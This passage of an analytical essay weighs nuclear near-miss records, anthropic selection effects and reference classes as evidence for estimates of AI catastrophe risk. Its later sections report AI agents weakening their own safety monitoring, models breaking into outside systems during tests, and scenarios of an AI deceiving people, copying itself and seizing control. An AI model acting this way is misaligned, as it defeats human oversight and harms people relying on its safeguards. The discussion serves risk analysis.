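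Turchin settles on 100 near misses per catastrophe, arguing that the fields with the most dangerous near misses will produce most of the catastrophes. Counting epidemics as well as nuclear incidents, Turchin estimates that the world has about one near miss a year and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

Turchin reaches two conclusions about the Cold War that seem to conflict. In the post's summary, Turchin suggests that nuclear war was very likely and that we live in an improbable world where it did not happen. In the main text, Turchin finds nothing in the ratios to show that the absence of war needs such an explanation. The conclusions differ because they assume different numbers of near misses. If there were 60, each with a 1% chance of causing a war, the chance of no war is 55%. The summary is based on the assumption that there were many more than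 we know of, and a commenter guesses that only one in ten is public. With 600 near misses at the same 1% risk, the chance of no war falls to 0.2%. But there is no reason to keep the risk at 1% when the count rises tenfold, because 600 near misses without a war would be good evidence that each one was less dangerous than that.

One reader kept Turchin's method and varied the inputs. The Cold War took up about 44 of the previous 70 years, or 63 years per century. If there was one near miss in each Cold War year and one in 100 near misses led to catastrophe, the method gives 0.63 catastrophes per century. The result falls to 0.0021 if there was one near miss every ten Cold War years and one in 3,000 led to catastrophe.

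The reader reported these results as probabilities of 63% and 0.21% per century, but they are expected numbers of catastrophes. Baum and colleagues explain the difference with an event that has a rate of 0.1 a year. It happens ten times in an average century, and a probability cannot exceed one. An expected number of 0.63 corresponds to a 47% chance of at least one catastrophe, while 0.0021 still corresponds to 0.21%. The high probability is over 200 times the low one, and survival does little to narrow the range because the chance of 81 years without a war is 60% at the high end and 99.8% at the low end.

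An industry more like nuclear forces might give a better ratio. Turchin suggests nuclear power, but the ratios in an International Atomic Energy Agency report range from a few near misses per accident to thousands. The reader suggests medicine, where routine paperwork can also have drastic consequences. People may take more care when a mistake would be worse. If so, ratios from ordinary workplaces exaggerate the danger of a nuclear near miss. However, ordinary workplaces learn from their accidents, whereas nuclear forces have had no accidental war to learn from.

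### Histories that leave no one to study them

Some people doubt that survival is evidence of safety at all. Nobody can look back on a war that killed everyone, so people will always find that they have survived, however dangerous their world is. This distortion is called an observer selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the effect makes people underestimate the risk of natural disasters. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 100 such planets. Fifty have no eruption, and people survive on only five of the other 50. Of the 55 planets where someone can check the geological record, five, or 9%, had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows with the deadliness of the event, and if an event would certainly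 kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues think that estimates based on history deserve no confidence.

They list nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence, but they focus on natural hazards and say that deep history is generally a poor guide to human-made ones. Others apply the argument to the Cold War. In its bluntest form, the argument is that the world would look the same to us whether humanity's odds of surviving had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion, so we can't infer the risk from the fact that we survived.

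Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is itself evidence of a low rate. Suppose a planet's people have lived through 11 periods and find one eruption in their past. If the chance of an eruption were one in two per period, this history would have a probability of 0.05%. If the chance were one in 11, the probability would be 3.9%, about 70 times higher. The obvious estimate, one eruption in 11 periods, is therefore better. Correcting it upwards by a factor of 5.5, to one in two, ignores how few planets would still have people at that rate.

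Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on it. The Martian can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same information about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach a different conclusion just because such an eruption would have killed them.

Thomas expects controversy over the argument's assumption that people in ordinary situations should match their confidence to known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. An alternative is to apply those chances to an imaginary person who does not yet know who or where they are. Learning who they are can then shift the probabilities, which may bring the selection effect back. Thomas thinks everyday reasoning about chance should not depend on such a strange starting point.

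The essay *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* objects that observer selection would also "explain" facts that nobody uses it to explain. Anyone who knows that King George VI had five siblings cannot be living in a history where he had six, yet nobody explains the size of the royal family that way. Commenters reply that a nuclear war, unlike a royal birth, changes how many people are alive to ask the question. That reply is fair, but it doesn't answer another of the essay's objections, that if selection keeps us from observing histories with great setbacks, it is odd that ours contains two world wars.

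### A war with survivors

Even if the selection effect is real, its size depends on how many people a nuclear war would leave alive. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a student's forum paper that defends the effect, gives a formula for this. It assumes that there are many parallel worlds. If a share X of them has had a nuclear war, and A and B are the average populations of worlds with and without one, then the share of people who have a war in their past is:

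Y = AX/[AX + B(1 − X)]

The paper assumes a nuclear war would reduce the population by 95%. Applying its formula to 81 years at each of the three annual rates gives the share of people who would find no nuclear war in their past, depending on how deadly the war is.

| Annual rate | No selection effect | War removes 25% of people | War removes 95% | War removes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% | 97% | 99.8% | 100% |
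| 1% | 44% | 52% | 94% | 100% |
| 7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6% | 100% |

Survival is worthless as evidence about the risk of nuclear war only if a war would kill everyone. If it would kill 95% of people, a past without war is still more than 14 times as likely if the annual risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 7%. If it would kill a quarter, the selection effect hardly matters. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a blog post about mutually assured destruction, similarly argues that survival is better evidence that deterrence worked the more people a war would have left alive.

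It may be better, though, to count only the people interested in such questions rather than the whole population. A commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war with a billion deaths would cut their number to a tenth, because most of the universities that study these questions would be gone and survivors would be busy staying alive. By that measure, such a war would have the same selection effect as one that killed 90% of humanity.

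The selection effect is weakest for the smallest nuclear wars. If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962 and the fighting had stopped there, nearly as many people would be alive today to read about it. The same is true of a war that destroyed a single city. If the near misses were often as close as the most alarming accounts suggest, we might expect at least one such event by now, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Selection can explain this only if almost any use of a nuclear weapon would grow into a war that left very few survivors.

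### Whether the risk has fallen

These calculations treat the rate as constant, but accidental war may have become less likely. The Cold War is over, and the people who run warning systems have decades of false alarms to learn from. They know, for instance, that sunlight on clouds or a research rocket can look like an attack. Partly for this reason, the commenter who applied Laplace's rule thought a figure ten times lower, about 0.1% a year, could be reasonable for an ordinary year.

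Survival cannot confirm such a fall, because it was likely at either level of risk. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one in the 35 years since the Soviet Union broke up would be 70%, compared with 97% if the risk were 0.1% a year. Greater safety in the United States and Russia also doesn't guarantee greater safety everywhere. A commenter on Turchin's post points out that more countries now have nuclear weapons and cites the 2001 standoff between India and Pakistan.

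Publicly known near misses seem to have become rarer. The Chatham House list, published in 2014, has no case after 2002. But governments would probably still be hiding any recent incidents, as another comment on the post concedes. Barrett and colleagues know of no recent American false alarms, and they suspect this is mainly because NORAD stopped publishing its counts. They point to other kinds of mistakes that did become public, such as a 2007 flight that accidentally carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles.

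Classified American documents often stay secret for about 25 years, so the files on incidents since 2001 may still be closed. If they contain as many near misses as the Cold War files, the apparent decline in near misses is due only to the delay in releasing records.

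## How the nuclear record enters estimates of AI risk

In a table in *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of several threats will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) in the next hundred years. He gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance and AI a 1 in 10 chance. Each figure is the product of two probabilities, as Ord explained in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

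| Threat | Chance that it arises within a century | Chance that it then ends humanity's potential | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% (a full-scale war) | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI | 50% (AI more intelligent than humans) | 20% (humanity loses control of its future) | 10% |

Near misses appear to contribute little even to the nuclear figure. Ord agreed when Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that the 5% came mainly from geopolitics and which countries were likely to fight. That 5% works out at about 0.05% a year, the same as the superforecasters' rate and far below the false-alarm model's median of 0.9%. If Ord had used that median and assumed that every mistaken launch would lead to a full-scale war, the nuclear figure would have risen from 0.1% to about 1.2%, and the AI figure would have stayed at 10%.

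Ord's 2% estimate depends mostly on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Ord found that the scientists who now study it do not expect it to kill everyone. New Zealand, for example, could probably fish and keep an industrial society going. He did not go lower because future arsenals might be much larger and because nuclear war may have effects that nobody has modelled, just as nobody proposed nuclear winter until nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years.

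Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field, and it agrees with surveys of AI experts and the public. He based the 20% on how hard researchers are finding it to make AI share human values. He did not derive either number from nuclear incidents, including those in the book's appendix on nuclear weapons accidents. The 10% is not an estimate of extinction, since Ord thinks an AI that took control might well keep people alive.

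Ord says in the book that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds even that surprisingly precise and suspects that errors of 10 to 50 times are possible. Ord allows more uncertainty in the interview, where he says that 2% would not be very different from his 10%, and that the chance of humans losing control, if AI surpasses them, is between 5% and 95%. Multiplying that range by his 50% chance that AI surpasses humans gives an overall chance of 2.5% to 47.5%. Johannes Kattan, in *Extinction risks and resilience*, warns that putting numbers on these risks does not mean anyone has done a reliable statistical analysis.

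It is also unclear what the 10% covers. Aird asks whether it includes people misusing AI that obeys them, or AI that makes nuclear war more likely by upsetting deterrence. A nuclear war that began that way could belong in either the AI row or the nuclear war row of Ord's table.

Ord (2024) has since judged, in *The Precipice revisited*, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race have increased the risk of nuclear war. The lecture's abstract also describes greater public awareness of AI's dangers and a move towards regulation, but it gives no new probability for either threat.

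### What Ord takes from nuclear history

Ord does use nuclear history in the interview, for two other purposes. One is to answer the objection that people would never build something that obviously endangered them. He replies that they built nuclear arsenals because they had strategic reasons to. Some planners even counted mutual destruction as an advantage. He also expects that people will disagree about how dangerous an AI system is, and that those who think the danger is small will go ahead.

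One weakness of the comparison is that a nuclear arsenal is useful to its owner because it threatens someone else, whereas an AI that nobody can control threatens its makers too. The Manhattan Project offers a closer parallel. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in the summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, recount how the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, had the calculation checked. The checkers concluded that Teller was wrong but called further work "highly desirable". According to Wiblin and colleagues, many of the scientists still feared that they had missed something, and as far as anyone knows, nobody told the president. The project went ahead. This is a single case, and the scientists had good reason to think the danger was remote, but they still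 accepted some risk to everyone, including themselves.

Koehler noticed that Ord's estimates tend to be higher for threats with less precedent, and Ord agreed that there was a strong connection. A long record without a catastrophe shows that the rate must be low. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, so Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The same reasoning gives a much weaker limit of 2% per century for a civilisation with 50 centuries of cities and writing, and 50% for one with two centuries of industry. AI that surpasses humans has no record, so this method sets no limit on its risk.

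However, the absence of a limit is not evidence that the risk is high, because both 10% and 0.01% remain possible. Choosing between them requires other grounds. Ord acknowledges that estimates like his for AI are the ones new evidence could change most.

Koehler objected that an unprecedented risk should start with a low prior, and that the estimate should stay low if the evidence is weak. Ord replied that this confuses probability with the burden of proof. Scientists may demand strong evidence for a startling claim to guard against bias and false positives, but he argued that someone estimating a probability should start from a realistic estimate, whether or not it is startling. On his reading, the typical AI researcher sees about a 50% chance that AI will surpass humans this century, and Ord sees no reason to start by assuming that humans would stay in charge.

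Koehler pointed out that people are most uncertain about dangers they have not thought of, so treating uncertainty as a reason for alarm could make everything alarming. Ord agreed that uncertainty was not enough. He said he would be much less concerned without two arguments: that humans owe their power over other species to their intelligence, and that an AI pursuing a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them. His estimate therefore depends on how good those arguments are, which nuclear history can't settle.

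Ord is right that a burden of proof is not a probability, but the historical record can justify a low prior. People have feared that many things could end humanity, and none of them has. How low the prior should be depends on which of these fears are counted.

### Five lists and five answers

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several such lists. The document, which its author calls a rough, non-academic exercise, looks for reference classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong and calculates a prior from each one. These are the average chances of human extinction within 50 years:

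| Reference class | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 59% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The estimate based on newly dominant species is more than 1,200 times the one based on known extinction risks. Nuclear war is named only in the class with the lowest average, where it is listed at 5 in 10 million a year.

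Pamlin and Armstrong's full report gives two probabilities for nuclear war over the next 100 years: a 5% chance of damage severe enough to start a chain of events that could end civilisation, and a 0.005% chance that civilisation collapses for good or everyone dies. The second averages 5 in 10 million a year. The report attributes both numbers to "available assessments", and its main text shows no calculation behind them. Its summary calls its probabilities "placeholder estimates" that later work should replace.

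The report says that the world narrowly avoided full-scale nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, the Petrov incident and the Norwegian rocket incident, and it cites Hellman's work and the false-alarm model's mean of 2% a year. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a century would be 87%. That fits with a 5% chance of passing the report's threshold only if most such launches would do far less damage than people usually imagine. The near misses therefore support the report's claim that the danger is real, but they have no visible link to the number that Freitas-Groff borrowed.

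The nuclear war estimate hardly affects the result. Freitas-Groff's class contains 16 yearly figures. In a simple average, a single estimate for bioterrorism contributes about 62% of the total and nuclear war less than 3%. Removing nuclear war would slightly raise the average, because its figure is below the mean. Replacing it with Ord's 1 in 1,000 per century, which is 20 times higher, would raise the average chance over 50 years from about 0.006% to 0.009%. Even with a large error in the nuclear estimate, the average for this class would remain hundreds of times below the averages for inventions and species.

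The figure for past inventions depends on how Freitas-Groff counts them. None has caused extinction, so a formula much like Laplace's rule supplies the estimate:

1/(2n + 2)

Here n is the number of earlier inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. The estimate is 5% if n is 9 and 0.6% if n is 80. Grouping related inventions into categories lowers n and raises the estimate, even though the historical evidence is the same. Freitas-Groff suggests treating these results as an upper bound, since they ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

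The choice matters just as much for species. About half of all large animal species went extinct after humans arrived. Treating humans as the only relevant species gives a figure of 50%. Dividing by the eight species of great apes, on the grounds that the other seven are also intelligent and caused no such extinctions, gives 6%. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with its own preferred comparison. Freitas-Groff accepts the description but thinks the exercise is still useful because it shows which comparison someone must believe to reach a high or low number. That seems right. Someone who says AI has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction is treating it like an asteroid, while someone who says 1 in 15 is treating it like the arrival of humans. Because they disagree about what AI is,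 more data on nuclear false alarms would not bring them closer to agreement.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species comparison, followed by known extinction risks. Averaging all the classes gives a 50-year extinction prior of about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on the kind of average. Ord's 10% is for a longer period and includes loss of control without extinction, so it isn't directly comparable. Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control are much higher, at 16% to 26%.

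### How AI differs from a warning system

A rate from one field can inform estimates in another only if the two fields are alike in the ways that produce the rate. An analyst must first decide what counts as one trial. For nuclear war, it might be a year, a crisis or a false alarm, and there have been many of each. For AI, it could be a training run, a released model, a company or a year of use. Freitas-Groff found that about 0.03% of AI companies founded after 1982 had a reported "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or almost killed many people or caused serious disruption at a national or larger scale. The share was 11% among major AI companies, more than 300 times as high. Ord's 20% estimate concerns a transition that happens once, so there are no earlier trials to count.

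For past near misses to serve as a base rate, the hazard also has to be reasonably stable. Nuclear risk has changed with politics and technology, but the officers who used early-warning systems in 1979 and 1995 faced recognisably the same problem. AI systems gain new abilities with each generation, so Freitas-Groff expects the record of past systems to understate the danger from more capable ones. The record could also overstate the danger if developers learn to fix the faults that caused the early incidents.

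A more basic difference is that an AI system may act against its own safeguards. The satellites behind Petrov's false alarm had no goals, so officers could check one sensor against another without having to suspect deception. Ord describes an AI that copies itself to millions of poorly protected computers and gets people to help by paying, threatening or tricking them. He compares this with Hitler and Stalin, who each began as one person and gained power by influencing others. Freitas-Groff thinks that known extinction risks set too low a benchmark for AI because an AI could act deliberately. An accident is unlikely to kill every human, but a system that pursued that outcome could look for survivors.

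This difference depends on what kind of AI people build. In 2020 Ord said he would be much less worried about a system that only answered questions and could not be turned into an agent, meaning a system that acts to achieve a goal. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he described how reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks, has since made language models pursue goals and sometimes deceive people. According to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the AI developer OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

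If a system can interfere with monitoring, a record with no incidents is harder to interpret. When American officers dismissed a false alarm, they learned that their checks worked. But a year with no reported AI incidents could mean that the systems behaved well or that the monitors missed incidents.

A small AI failure may be easier to stop than a small nuclear one, but a very large AI failure could be harder to recover from. Engineers can usually shut down an AI system that misbehaves early on, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. But a nuclear war would involve a limited number of warheads and would probably spare some countries, which is why Ord's second nuclear factor is only 2%. He thinks an AI that had built up the power of a state would be almost impossible to eradicate.

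### The AI incidents of 2026

There are now AI incidents to count as well. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. These incidents are more directly relevant to AI risk than any nuclear false alarm because they involve AI agents doing things their developers did not intend.

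These incidents are still a poor basis for a yearly probability of catastrophe, because the escalation probability is again unknown. Here, that is the chance that an incident like one of these would have ended in catastrophe. If it were 1 in 100 for each of the 23 cases, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be 79%. If it were 1 in a million, the chance would be almost 100%. A safe outcome is likely either way, so it is only weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. As with nuclear near misses, a longer list would not solve this problem without separate evidence of how dangerous each incident was.

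Analysts can name the steps that remain between a nuclear false alarm and a launch, but there is no agreed sequence of steps from an AI agent breaking into a computer system to humanity losing control of its future. Some of the 23 incidents may have been early steps in such a sequence, and others may have had no way of leading to catastrophe.

Extrapolating from the damage that incidents have caused does not avoid the problem. Freitas-Groff tried this with an earlier public database, which contained at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and more plausibly fewer than ten. One kind of statistical curve fitted to the data gave no measurable chance of an incident that killed eight billion people, while another gave a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of whether it matched the data.

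The published cases also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, how closely the companies watched them and how many incidents went undetected or unpublished. A company that looks harder and discloses more will have a longer list of incidents, just as the United States has a longer list of nuclear false alarms. Reports would be more useful if they recorded which safeguards the agent got past in each incident, what stopped it and whether that would also have stopped a more capable system.
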